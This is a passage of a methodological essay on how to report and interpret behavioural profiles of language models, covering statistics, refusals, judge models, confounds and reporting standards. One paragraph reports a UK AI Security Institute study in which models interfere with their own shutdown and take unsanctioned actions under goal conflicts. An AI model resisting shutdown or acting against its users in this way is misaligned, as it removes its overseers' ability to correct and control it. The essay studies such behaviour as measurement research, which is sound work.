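The 7-point difference is 2.33 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. As Gelman and Loken explain, that p-value does not have its usual meaning if the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the responses. A Bonferroni correction cannot fully fix this, because nobody knows how many comparisons the researchers would have considered if the responses had been different.

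There is therefore a good case for reporting effect sizes with intervals in an exploratory profile and leaving out significance tests. An effect size is the size of a difference, and percentage points are the clearest unit here. The odds ratio for the 7-point difference is about 1.3, which many readers would wrongly take to mean that A is honest 30% more often. The interval shows which differences fit the data reasonably well, including ones too small to matter. Readers can't tell from the p-value of 0.02 that the observed difference is 7 points or that the true difference could be 1 point.

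Leaving out the tests does not remove the problem of searching through many comparisons. A 95% interval excludes zero exactly when the corresponding p-value is below 0.05, so readers can turn an interval of 1 to 13 back into a test. If the researchers publish only the pair with the largest gap, its interval will also be centred on a difference that is probably too large. The remedy is to publish the intervals for all 15 pairs and both wordings, and not to treat "excludes zero" as a pass mark.

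Some researchers will still want p-values, or a journal will insist on them. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), the researchers corrected their primary tests for multiple comparisons, kept exploratory analyses outside the correction, and gave the uncorrected p-values for these in the text. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), they state that certain tests are "exploratory and not multiplicity-adjusted". Both disclosures are honest, but a reader without statistical training may not see what follows from them. A plainer warning would be:

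*We chose this comparison after seeing the results. Its p-value does not allow for the other comparisons we made or could have made, so it is not evidence that the difference would appear again.*

The warning should stand beside the p-value, since few people who copy a number out of a table will go looking for a footnote.

### Refusals and unusable answers

Models sometimes refuse, ask for more information, ignore the required format or return nothing. Suppose that in the first wording models E and F gave these responses:

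| | Honest | Followed the instruction | Neither | Honest, leaving out "neither" | Honest, out of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 400 | 350 | 250 | 53% | 40% |
| Model F | 500 | 480 | 20 | 51% | 50% |

Model E looks slightly more honest than model F if the researchers drop the unclear responses, but 10 points less honest if they keep them in the total. The clearest solution is to publish the number of honest, dishonest and unclear responses for every model, because unclear responses are also part of a model's behaviour.

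*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) shows how dropping refusals can hide the bias a study is meant to measure. The study asked three models about people with mental health conditions, varying whether the person was American or North Korean. Only Llama 3.1 refused, and on one set of prompts it refused 43 of 60 questions about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. A standard audit would have deleted these refusals before measuring bias. Including them did not help, because the scoring tools that could tell biased from unbiased text mostly rated polite refusals as unbiased, which made Llama's treatment of North Koreans look fairer.

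One word list seemed to detect the problem, but only because it contained "can", which matched "I can't". In a second set of prompts, the filter missed twenty refusals because they used a curly apostrophe it did not recognise. This reduced the ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.76 to 1.15 and nearly hid the pattern. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates for each group alongside the scores, with a separate category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer.

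A small number of refusals can remove a lot of data. In *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), a model refused 37 of 1,500 questionnaire items, about 2.5%, but the rule for incomplete questionnaires excluded 5 of its 15 profiles. Refusals can also change which topics are analysed. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) omits from its main analysis every question that at least one model refused completely, including one about the respondent's left-right political position. This keeps the comparison fair but removes politically sensitive questions, where models may differ most.

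Shao and colleagues reported missing answers as a separate set of results. Across their nine models, 13.3% of questionnaire items had no valid answer after several attempts, but the rate ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, a difference the average alone would not show.

Researchers should also separate refusals from faults in their own software. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), the rule for detecting refusals flagged 121 answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In 118 of them, the model discussed the dilemma but declined to give a number. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports a more serious fault. The software had stored ratings for only 15.6% of 67,340 calls to GPT-5, and the researchers had already based the hypotheses for a preregistered follow-up on the resulting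 figures. They could correct the mistake because they had saved every raw reply.

### Checking the judge model

Reading 12,000 responses by hand is slow, so the invented study's researchers would probably use a judge model to decide which ones are honest. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how its mistakes affect the result. If the true rate of honesty is θ, the judge recognises a share q₁ of honest responses and a share q₀ of dishonest ones, then the rate it reports will be, on average,

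p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose people check a sample and find that the judge correctly labels 90% of honest responses and 80% of dishonest ones. A's 62% then corresponds to a true rate of 60%, and B's 55% to one of 50%. The true gap is 10 points rather than the measured 7, because a judge with the same error rates for every model shrinks the differences between them. But if the judge correctly labels 95% of B's dishonest responses, perhaps because B's lies are more obvious, B's true rate is about 59% and the gap is only about 1 point.

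One accuracy figure for the judge is not enough. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues that comparing models is more fragile than estimating one model's score, because a correction may not suit all models equally well.

An automatic scorer's error rate can also differ between prompt wordings. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested how often models made unsupported claims about films, cities and scientists that did not exist, under prompts that applied different kinds of pressure. The automatic scorer's overall F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% between prompts. In one comparison, a more insistent prompt raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 according to a second AI rater. The samples behind the false-positive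 rates were small enough that chance could explain the spread, and the reference raters were AI models, so the study is better evidence that the risk exists than of how large it is.

People need to provide the reference labels because judge models can share the same errors. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judge models' ratings of other models' behaviour agreed with what those models said about themselves, but human ratings of the same samples did not. Using several judge models would not have exposed this disagreement.

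For the invented study, two people could label 50 randomly chosen responses from each model in each wording, 600 in all, without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name. The report would give their agreement, then the judge's error rates for each model and wording. It should also include the uncertainty about those error rates in the margins on the corrected scores. Even with 100 honest and 100 dishonest responses from model A in the labelled sample, that uncertainty alone would give A's corrected score a margin of about 7 points.

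A judge model may also give different verdicts on the same answers. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. She ran eight versions of the judge's instructions and reported all of them. Repeating the default version changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts, but the overall score moved by about a point because the changes mostly cancelled out. A judge this inconsistent may be good enough for an average, but anyone who quotes a single verdict, such as one on an alarming response from model D, should have a person check it.

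### Charts, rankings and personality types

Profiles often appear as radar charts, in which each score is a point on a spoke and a line joins the points into a shape. Shao and colleagues drew a 20-spoke chart for each of their nine models. The shapes are easy to recognise, but their area depends on the order of the spokes. For a model with three scores of 0.9 and three of 0.3, the shape is 44% larger if the high scores are next to each other than if high and low scores alternate. Doubling every score also quadruples the area. Intervals are hard to draw on a radar chart, and most radar charts leave them out. A plain chart with one row per score, a dot for each model and a line for its interval avoids these problems.

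Rankings exaggerate small differences because a gap of half a point and a gap of 20 points both count as one place. On the average of both wordings, A ranks above B by half a point. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports that changing the prompt moved individual models by up to ten places on one measure, because the models in the middle had almost the same scores. Yorke's three identical runs ranked one model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking. Researchers can instead give each model a range of ranks, or list the models alphabetically and let readers compare the intervals.

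Personality types discard even more information. Suppose the researchers call any model above 60% "The Truth-Teller" and any other model "The Diplomat". A is a Truth-Teller and B is a Diplomat with the first wording, but both are Diplomats with the second. A's interval of 54% to 70% includes scores for both types. Types based on several dimensions are even less stable. If a model has an independent 90% chance of landing on the same side of each of four cut-offs when the researchers repeat the test, it has only a 66% chance of keeping its four-letter type.

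Pei and colleagues gave the name "The Executive" to two models with very different scores for resisting false premises. Names like this also suggest a whole character that nobody tested. Researchers who keep the types should print the underlying scores and cut-offs next to them, and state how many models changed type when they repeated or reworded the test.

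## What can be said about differences between models without claiming a cause?

Suppose model B chose honesty in 56% of its responses across both wordings, and model D in 44%. A company that uses B will want to know what would happen if it switched to D, and a journalist will want to know why D is less honest. Both questions need more evidence than these two percentages, and each needs a different kind.

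| Claim | In the invented study | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | In this test, B chose honesty in 56% of responses and D in 44% | The counts, their margins of error and the conditions of the test |
| Replacement | Putting D in B's place in this setup would lower the honesty rate by about 12 points | A controlled comparison, with the same dilemmas, wordings, settings and scoring for both |
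| Explanation | D is less honest because its developer trained it to please users | An experiment that changes the training and leaves everything else alone |

The claim that replacing model B with model D would change the results is causal, but researchers can support it fairly easily because they can make the replacement themselves. They can send both models the same dilemmas, so neither gets harder ones. They should also run both models over the same days, in shuffled order and with the same length limit. A measured gap could still come from the judge model making more errors on one model's responses, or from a general habit in one model, such as adding caveats to everything.

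The replacement claim covers the tested system as a whole. If D's provider adds a hidden instruction to do what users ask, that instruction is part of what the researchers tested. Anyone who uses D through the same service in the same way will get its effect. The 12 points may not apply to a company that runs D elsewhere or adds a long system prompt of its own.

To support the explanation, the researchers would need to know what D would have done if its developer had trained it differently and changed nothing else. Nobody has built that model, and B is not a substitute because it comes from another company and differs from D in many ways.

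### Properties that vary together

Two finished models from different developers usually differ in training text, size, release date and post-training, the later stage which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. They may also run with different hidden instructions and default settings. Any of these differences, alone or together, could explain a gap in honesty.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) shows how easily one property of a model can be mistaken for another. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", asked for one-word answers, and scored how unusual each model's answers were compared with the other models'. Within the product lines of six major providers, newer models gave more conventional answers (the correlation between release date and unusualness was −0.27, p = 0.042). But providers release small and large models at different times, and when he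 compared small models only with small ones and large with large, the correlation shrank to −0.12 (p = 0.42). He concludes that he can't separate size, release date and intensity of post-training in his sample because they vary together.

Statistical adjustment helps only with properties that researchers have measured, and its results depend on which ones they include. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes by French users comparing answers from two anonymous models. An answer with more bold text had 27% higher odds of winning for each standard deviation of difference. This fell to 19% when they included other formatting, and to 11% when they added length and language features, on a slightly smaller set of votes. They warn that adjusting for length may remove real quality as well as bias, since a longer answer may be more complete.

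They had 116 models, but the invented study has six. A regression with an intercept and five properties can usually fit six scores exactly, whatever they are, so the study's researchers could "explain" their results by size, date, developer and openness without learning anything.

### What to record about each tested system

Readers cannot interpret a difference between two systems unless they know what the systems were, so the record should describe each one.

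| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact version name, and the dates of the first and last calls | A company can change the system behind a name |
| Access route: the developer's own service, another host or the researchers' computer, with any compression of the model | A compressed copy of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on Parikh's own computer scored 3.57 for unusual answers, and the hosted version 1.90 |
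| System prompt, including a statement if the researchers sent none | The software around the open model OLMo-3 inserts a default system prompt when the researcher sends none |
| Chat template, meaning the layout that a model expects around each message | The wrong layout can reverse a result |
| Temperature requested, and whether it had any effect | 47 of the 105 services that Parikh tested ignored a request for temperature 0 |
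| Reasoning setting | With reasoning switched off, 22 of 25 models gave less conventional answers |
| Length limit, tools and retries | Some reasoning models used up their whole allowance before answering |
| Developer, base model and any known parent or teacher model | Related models are not independent cases |

The evidence on system prompts and chat templates comes from Reblitz-Richardson, who compared what models judged to be right with what they chose to do. With nothing at stake and no chat template, OLMo-3 looked more cautious when acting than when judging (a gap of −3.8 percentage points). With the template, it looked less cautious when acting (+5.5 points). He had planned a check for this, and without it he could have attributed the false caution to the model's post-training.

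Researchers can test whether a service applies the temperature setting by repeating some prompts at temperature 0 and checking whether the answers vary less than at a higher temperature. If they don't, "temperature 0" in the methods section describes only the setting the researchers requested.

The date of testing made little difference to the overall pattern of answers in Parikh's data. He compared 41 models' July answers with their September and October answers, and the pattern had changed no more than it would between two random halves of the same runs. This comparison covers only three months of one-word answers, so it is weak evidence about refusals or honesty, which companies have more reason to adjust.

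Companies keep some of this information private. The record should then say so. In the invented study, the entry for D might read:

*Model D, version of 4 May, called through its developer's service between 2 and 9 June. We sent no system prompt and requested temperature 1. We left reasoning at the provider's default. The developer does not disclose whether it adds instructions of its own.*

### Why related models are not independent cases

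A behaviour looks more general if it appears in three models than if it appears in only one, but the evidence is much weaker if all three learned it from the same source.

Models can inherit behaviour through distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) explains that the student can keep detectable traces of its teacher, so agreement between two models may be inherited. Many developers also use model-written examples in post-training. Some of an open model's behaviour may therefore come from another company's closed model, and the public may never learn this.

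*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the resemblance between two models by how often they gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so leading models from rival companies may be less independent than they seem.

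Parikh found that related models resemble each other even in one-word answers. For 56 of the 93 models that had a relative in his sample, the model with the most similar unusual answers was a relative. He would have expected about 43 if relatives shared only general habits, such as how often they avoid the most popular answer. He could not show that any particular pair of models was unusually similar, because two models share too few rare answers across the 96 categories.

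Comparisons between pairs of models are not independent when the same model appears in several pairs. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) compares 20 variants from a family of models that researchers trained with known settings. These variants form 190 pairs, and each variant appears in 19 of them, so the paper warns against treating the pairs as independent observations. One interval, which accounted for the choice of test items, suggested that a difference in training steps mattered, but a permutation test gave p = 0.573.

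Repeated responses are even further from being independent cases. Lin points out that responses from one model version share the same parameters and training history. Even when they are independent draws from that model, they are not like answers from different people. The invented study has 12,000 responses, but at most six cases for a question about kinds of model, and it may have closer to three because the six models come from three developers.

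### The open versus closed contrast

The researchers want to know whether open-weight models are more honest than closed ones. Suppose every open model had scored higher on honesty than every closed one.

| Developer | Open model | Closed model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A: 71% | B: 58% | +13 points |
| Second | C: 66% | D: 52% | +14 points |
| Third | E: 64% | F: 49% | +15 points |
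| Average | 67% | 53% | +14 points |

If the researchers treat every response as a separate case, they have 6,000 per group. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.9 points, so the gap is nearly 16 standard errors wide and the p-value is practically zero. But that calculation only tests whether these six models would produce a gap again on similar prompts, and the researchers want to know about open and closed models in general.

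An exact test treats the models as the cases. If openness had nothing to do with honesty, the label "open" could just as well have fallen on any three of the six models. There are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways to choose three from six. Only one of them puts "open" on the three highest scores, and only one puts it on the three lowest. A two-sided test counts both, so the smallest possible p-value is

2/20 = 0.10.

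The table also pairs the models by developer, which is sensible because A and B probably share data and methods. In a paired test, the labels can be swapped only within a pair. Three pairs give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements. The open model is ahead in all three pairs in one arrangement and behind in all three in another, so the smallest possible p-value is

2/8 = 0.25.

Neither p-value can fall below 0.05, however large the gap is and however many dilemmas the researchers write. To get below 0.05, they would need more models. With four open and four closed models, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03. With pairs, they would need six developers, for a minimum of 2/64, also about 0.03.

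More models would not solve the other problem, which is that companies choose which models to release openly. If they tend to release the smaller ones, a reliable gap between open and closed models could be a gap between small and large ones. The exact test assumes that the open and closed labels are interchangeable, but companies don't assign them at random.

The best presentation is probably the six scores themselves, with a sentence such as:

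*All three open models chose honesty more often than all three closed ones. Six models from three developers are too few to show whether this holds for other models, and we did not test whether openness itself makes a difference.*

### How published profiles word their differences

*Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* (Tlaie, 2024) reports that the proprietary models tested were mostly utilitarian, meaning they judged actions by their consequences, while the open-weight models leaned towards ethics based on values and duties. Tlaie suggested that the difference might partly reflect how companies train proprietary models.

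"Might, in part" is a reasonable hedge, but his methods contain other candidates. The open models he lists were Gemma-2B, Llama-2-7B and Starling-LM-7B, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and he ran them on a laptop. The closed ones included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, which were almost certainly far larger, and he reached them through OpenAI's service or Poe, a chat platform. So openness, size and access route all changed together. These models are now old, and the finding is mainly of historical interest. A safer wording would have been:

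*Two judge models classified the closed models' answers as utilitarian more often than those of the open models. The open models were also much smaller, and we reached the two groups in different ways.*

Pei and colleagues wrote that the clustering of models in two personality types "likely reflects common alignment incentives". To test this, they would need to see whether models whose developers had different incentives, or none, got other types. They tried Llama 3.1 405B before its instruction training, but it couldn't follow the prompts. They call this failure a "powerful empirical control case". It shows that a model needs some training in following instructions to take their test, but not what personality type the model would have had without that training.

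There are other possible explanations. The models learned from overlapping text, and a single judge model assigned every type and may favour those two. The sentence could become:

*Our judge model gave sixteen of the eighteen models one of two types. We did not test why. Similar training goals, similar training data and the judge's own habits are all possible reasons.*

A claim that something has no effect is also a causal claim. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested how 25 models interpret sentences such as "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you 50$", which people normally take to mean that they will get nothing if they don't mow. Mean accuracy was 0.668 for closed models and 0.626 for open models, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.58). The abstract says that accuracy was "neither predicted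 nor boosted" by open or closed status, and the word "boosted" makes this a causal claim.

Both verbs go too far. A non-significant difference between 11 closed and 14 open models is compatible with no difference and with a fairly large one. "Boosted" adds a statement about cause, although their limitations section says that uneven model characteristics prevent strong causal inferences. The open group included everything from a small question-answering model to Kimi K2, and all of the closed models came through a single service, OpenRouter, while the open ones came through three. I would expect few readers of the abstract to reach that section. The abstract could have said:

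*We found no significant difference in accuracy between open and closed models, but our sample could not show whether openness matters.*

Two of Reblitz-Richardson's five instruction-trained models acted against their own moral judgement more often under pressure, and he writes that they "carry" this gap. He explains in an appendix that the word "claims presence and not the step that produced it". His registered plan had used names such as "installed" and "inherited, not installed" for possible results. He keeps those names only when quoting the plan, because they refer to where the gap came from.

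The verb "carries" is helpful, but the paper defines it in an appendix, and someone who has not read the definition might think that a model that "carries" a trait brought it from somewhere. "Showed the gap in our test" would need no definition. The paper's subtitle also makes an openly causal claim, that post-training "decides" whether models act on their judgement. The paper has some evidence for this from two models with the same starting weights.

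### Does it help to avoid the word "cause"?

Medical researchers have argued for years about when to use causal language, because they often cannot run experiments. JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, long told authors to keep causal words for randomised trials and to write about "associations" in other studies. The rule is meant to stop authors from claiming more than their data can support.

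In *The C-Word* (2018), the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argues that the rule makes research worse. Most people who study whether a habit is associated with a disease want to know whether it causes the disease, and they cannot explain their methods properly if they have to pretend otherwise. An association is a fact about the data, so adjusting it for other factors makes sense only if the researcher is trying to estimate an effect. Readers can judge whether the adjustment is adequate only if the researcher admits that aim. Hernán wants researchers to state the causal aim openly and then discuss how far the data fall short of it.

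For *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (2022), Haber, Wieten and colleagues had reviewers read 1,170 articles from 18 prominent journals to test whether careful wording avoids implying causation. "Associate" was the most common word for linking a possible cause to an outcome, yet more than half of the reviewers thought it implied some causation. In about 45% of the articles, the recommendations implied a stronger causal claim than the description of the results did. For instance, an author might write that a food is "associated with" a disease and then advise people to stop eating it.

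JAMA has since published a more open approach by Dahabreh and the journal's editor in chief, Bibbins-Domingo. *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies in Medical Journals* (2024) proposes that researchers state their causal question, the quantity that would answer it, the study design and the assumptions, then ask whether a causal interpretation is tenable.

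The danger on the other side is that readers remember the causal question and forget the assumptions. I think Hernán's argument is nevertheless the stronger one for behavioural profiles. "Openness is linked to honesty" sounds modest, but there is little reason to sort models by openness unless someone thinks it matters, and a reader may well choose a model on that basis. The researchers could write instead:

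*We would like to know whether releasing a model's weights leads developers to make it more honest. Our study cannot answer this, because the open models may also differ from the closed ones in size, age and training.*

This wording uses a causal phrase but claims less than the sentence with "linked". The next team can also see from it what they would have to control.

If the aim is descriptive, researchers should say why the data cannot support a causal claim. Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text was less strongly associated with votes in multi-turn conversations than in single exchanges. They call the difference "descriptive rather than causal" because users choose whether to continue a conversation. Giving this reason is more useful than the label alone because readers can see the specific problem. Kirgis says the differences he found between providers are "consistent with" an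 origin in post-training, which is fair because he adds that he cannot make a strong version of the claim. Without that caveat, the phrase can make almost any favoured explanation sound supported.

### Experiments that change the situation

The easiest way to support an explanation is to change something at random and see how the same model responds. Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute explain why this is more informative than comparing models' rates. Suppose one model interferes with its own shutdown much less often than others do. It may have a weaker tendency to preserve itself, or it may be less inclined to interfere with any process people have set up. The lower rate fits both explanations, but they predict different behaviour when the threat to the model is not a shutdown. Researchers can learn more by changing whether interference would work and seeing whether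 the model still tries.

Their preregistered study randomly varied twelve features of the situation and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings. Six features were "strategic", such as a conflict between the AI's goals and those of the people around it. The other six included the date in the scenario and the amount of irrelevant text.

They estimate how much each feature changes the odds of unsanctioned behaviour, using a separate baseline for each combination of model and setting. They use odds rather than percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much greater relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%. When a stated goal or a goal conflict clearly affected a model in a setting, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. Strategic and non-strategic features explained roughly equal amounts of behaviour.

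Randomisation shows that a feature changed the behaviour, but not what the change means. In one setting, a user asks an AI assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models almost always sent it unless their goals conflicted with the user's. The transcripts show that the models often asked the user for clarification first, so Järviniemi and colleagues think that the large effect, which looks like sabotage, may have a harmless explanation.

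Järviniemi and colleagues could not randomise the models themselves. Irrelevant text increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference to Google's. They report this as a difference between model families and do not explain it. They also sorted the models into four groups by capability, and the most consistent trend was that more capable models reacted more strongly to goal conflicts. But all three Meta models were in the least capable group, and the most capable group contained only Anthropic and OpenAI models, so capability was partly confounded with developer. The models also differed in their training and in how often they noticed they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say that their findings on differences between models should not be viewed as conclusive.

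Researchers can also change the model's internal activity. Tlaie did this with Gemma-2B on a dilemma about reporting a parent's crime, and could push its reasoning towards duties or towards consequences, although in his example its answer was still to report the parent. This is causal evidence about Gemma-2B, but it does not explain why his open and closed models differed.

### Comparing stages and recipes of training

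Some developers publish copies of a model from several points in its training. Parikh used these to find the stage at which models start giving the same answers as each other. The usual order is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, then preference optimisation, in which it learns which of two answers people or other models prefer, then reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for good results.

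For OLMo 3.1 32B, the score for unusual answers was 5.88 before post-training, 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning, and 2.18 and 2.15 after the next two stages. When prompted to "pick a word", the model never answered "serendipity" in 199 responses before post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%, and its share fell to 7% and then 2% after the next two stages.

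Fine-tuning seems mostly to have made the model act on a preference that it already had. A model without post-training doesn't answer questions in the normal way, so part of the change is simply that it learned to answer. Parikh therefore also looked at the probabilities it gave to a handful of popular answers. The version before post-training already ranked the most popular one first in 68% of the categories, the same share as after fine-tuning. Without this second measurement, he might have concluded that fine-tuning created the shared taste.

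Stage comparisons are also limited by the fixed order of the stages. Preference optimisation might have a small effect after one kind of fine-tuning and a larger one after another. The comparisons are possible only for models whose developers publish the copies from each stage, and Parikh says he can extend his results to the leading commercial models only by analogy.

Another option is to compare two models that different teams trained from the same starting weights. Meta and the research institute Ai2 both built assistants on Llama-3.1-8B, and Reblitz-Richardson tested both. Pressure widened the gap between acting and judging by 2.8 percentage points in Meta's version and by 0.1 points in Ai2's, Tulu 3, a difference of 2.7 points (interval 1.7 to 3.7). Both models had the same pretraining text, so it cannot explain the difference, which must have arisen later. Tulu 3 showed no gap even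 after its first stage of post-training.

This is good evidence that the recipe mattered for these two models. But a recipe combines data, method and chat template, and Reblitz-Richardson does not know which was responsible. He also declines to say whether Meta's recipe added the gap or Ai2's removed it, because he could test the starting model only in the raw text layout, which had given him misleading results before. With one finished model per recipe, nobody can tell how much the result would vary if the same team trained the model again.

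A controlled training experiment would deal with most of these problems. The researchers in the invented study can download model A, so they could make ten copies, pick five at random for extra training on conversations where the assistant gives in to the user, and train the other five on the same amount of ordinary conversation. With five copies in each group, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008, and because the researchers assigned the training at random, the labels really would be interchangeable. The experiment could show whether such conversations make A less honest, but not why D is less honest than B, since D's developer has not disclosed what D was trained on and outsiders can't retrain it.

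## Which reporting standards apply, and what do they leave out?

The researchers in the invented study cannot explain why D is less honest than B, but they can still publish what they observed, and they will probably look for a reporting standard to follow. Several exist, but governments and researchers wrote most of them for tests of what a model can do, and few include a question about whether the team planned its analysis. So an exploratory study of what models tend to do has to borrow from several.

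### Guidance from governments

NIST AI 800-2 is voluntary, official US guidance on testing language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that software can send to a model and score. NIST released it as a draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). NIST does not seem to have published a final version by early December.

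The last part of the draft covers analysis and reporting. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study the reliability of AI agents discuss its three practices:

- Evaluators should analyse their results statistically, allowing for the randomness in a model's answers and for the choice of questions. NIST warns that the format of the prompt can also shift results in ways that the statistics miss.
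- They should share the details and data of the evaluation. NIST suggests that they consider reporting results for each question as well as averages, and calls the release of transcripts an emerging practice.
- They should qualify their claims.

All of this would help the invented study. The two sources of variation account for the margins of ±1.8 and ±8 points for model A, and the warning about prompt format is relevant because the second wording reversed the order of A and B. Transcripts would also let a sceptical reader rescore every response under a different rule, but transcripts of the published runs wouldn't show the wordings that the team tried and discarded.

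NIST wrote the draft mainly for capabilities, but said that many of the practices also apply to other properties of a model's behaviour, such as robustness. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability barely improved. In their comment on the draft, they therefore asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to recommend rephrasing the prompts. Both practices would suit a behavioural profile as well as a capability test.

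In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons, a little-known organisation that promotes certification for AI agents, asks NIST to treat behavioural safety as a separate objective, because an agent can pass every capability test and still fail to tell consumers that it is not human. It also points out that NIST wrote its advice on qualified claims for technical readers, although insurers and other outsiders now act on evaluation results. This concern applies even more to profiles, because journalists and ordinary customers read them too.

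NIST said in January that it expected to write guidelines for further types of evaluation. In August it released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for designing assessments to suit an organisation's own goals. In November it released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a phrase now in the name of the centre responsible for the draft, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Uplift is how much a model's help improves people's performance on a task, so this draft is not about propensities either.

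The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a joint body of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. The document builds on the NIST draft and advises third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. It excludes propensity evaluations, the interpretation of results and the construction of new tests, all of which are part of the invented study.

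The network nevertheless has the best rule for exploratory work in any of the official documents. It says that evaluators who refine a test step by step should record what they changed at each iteration, why, and how the change affected the results. A team that did this could state how many wordings it tried and which ones it dropped. The network also asks evaluators to decide why they are testing and define what they are measuring before they run anything. That fixes the question in advance, but a team can define honesty precisely and still choose its comparisons after reading the responses.

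Canada's ISED wrote its guide for the same network's series of posts, but addresses it to every kind of evaluator. It proposes five minimum disclosures:

- the purpose of the test and the situations it applies to
- the method
- the model and its settings
- the limits on interpretation, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest.

The five conditions don't include planning the analysis in advance, and the guide doesn't mention preregistration. A team could meet all five with a comparison it found by searching.

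Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the developers of the most powerful models. Appendix 3 of that chapter, as the International Network summarises it, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result comes from what the researchers tested and not from a flaw in the method. External validity means the result holds outside the test, and reproducibility means someone else can get the same result.

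The Code covers propensities as well as capabilities, which makes it the closest official match for a behavioural profile. Its duty to show internal validity is also relevant to the problem of searching, because a circular analysis would not meet it. But that duty is broad, and a short question about how many versions the team tried would be easier to answer and to check. The Code places no duty on the academics and independent testers who publish many of the profiles.

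### Where advice on capabilities can mislead

Researchers who borrow from this guidance should be careful with the parts about eliciting a model's best performance. The International Network explains that finding the upper limit of a model's ability may require adjusting the prompts over several runs, for instance to reduce refusals. This is reasonable when a refusal hides what the model could do.

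In a propensity study, a refusal is part of the result. If the researchers reworded the dilemmas until model E's responses no longer included requests for more information, they would remove a quarter of the behaviour they set out to describe.

The network also accepts different prompts for different models when the aim is to find each model's best performance, as long as the scoring stays the same. But a profile of honesty has no best performance to aim for. If the researchers tuned the wording separately for models A and B, the gap between the two would partly reflect how much work they had put into each. They can avoid this by sending every wording to every model and reporting all the results.

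Researchers may have good reason to rewrite a confusing prompt, because a model's answer to a dilemma it misunderstands is not evidence about its honesty. They should rerun all six models on the new version and keep the old results, since a rewrite that happens to help one model can be mistaken for a clarification.

The network's advice on automatic scoring applies unchanged to profiles. The network warns that evaluators who automate their scoring may drift towards qualities that a machine can score easily, and away from the ones they care about. An evaluator measuring honesty, for example, might be tempted to count caveats. The network asks evaluators to treat automation as a deliberate choice and to check the scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

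### Proposals from researchers

Independent researchers have written more specific standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for the reports that companies publish alongside new models, and was written in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. It assesses the quality of the reporting, so a bad test can score well if its makers describe it fully.

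STREAM includes a direct question about planning. It asks whether a report gives "falsification" conditions for its conclusions, meaning results that would show them to be wrong, and whether it states if the team preregistered them. A team that registered nothing can say so and still give its conditions. The researchers in the invented study might write:

*We did not preregister this comparison. We would withdraw the claim that model D gives in more often in workplace dilemmas if a repeat with 100 new dilemmas showed a gap of less than three points.*

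They wrote this condition after seeing the data, so it doesn't strengthen their existing evidence. But it commits them to an interpretation of the next study and gives critics something specific to test.

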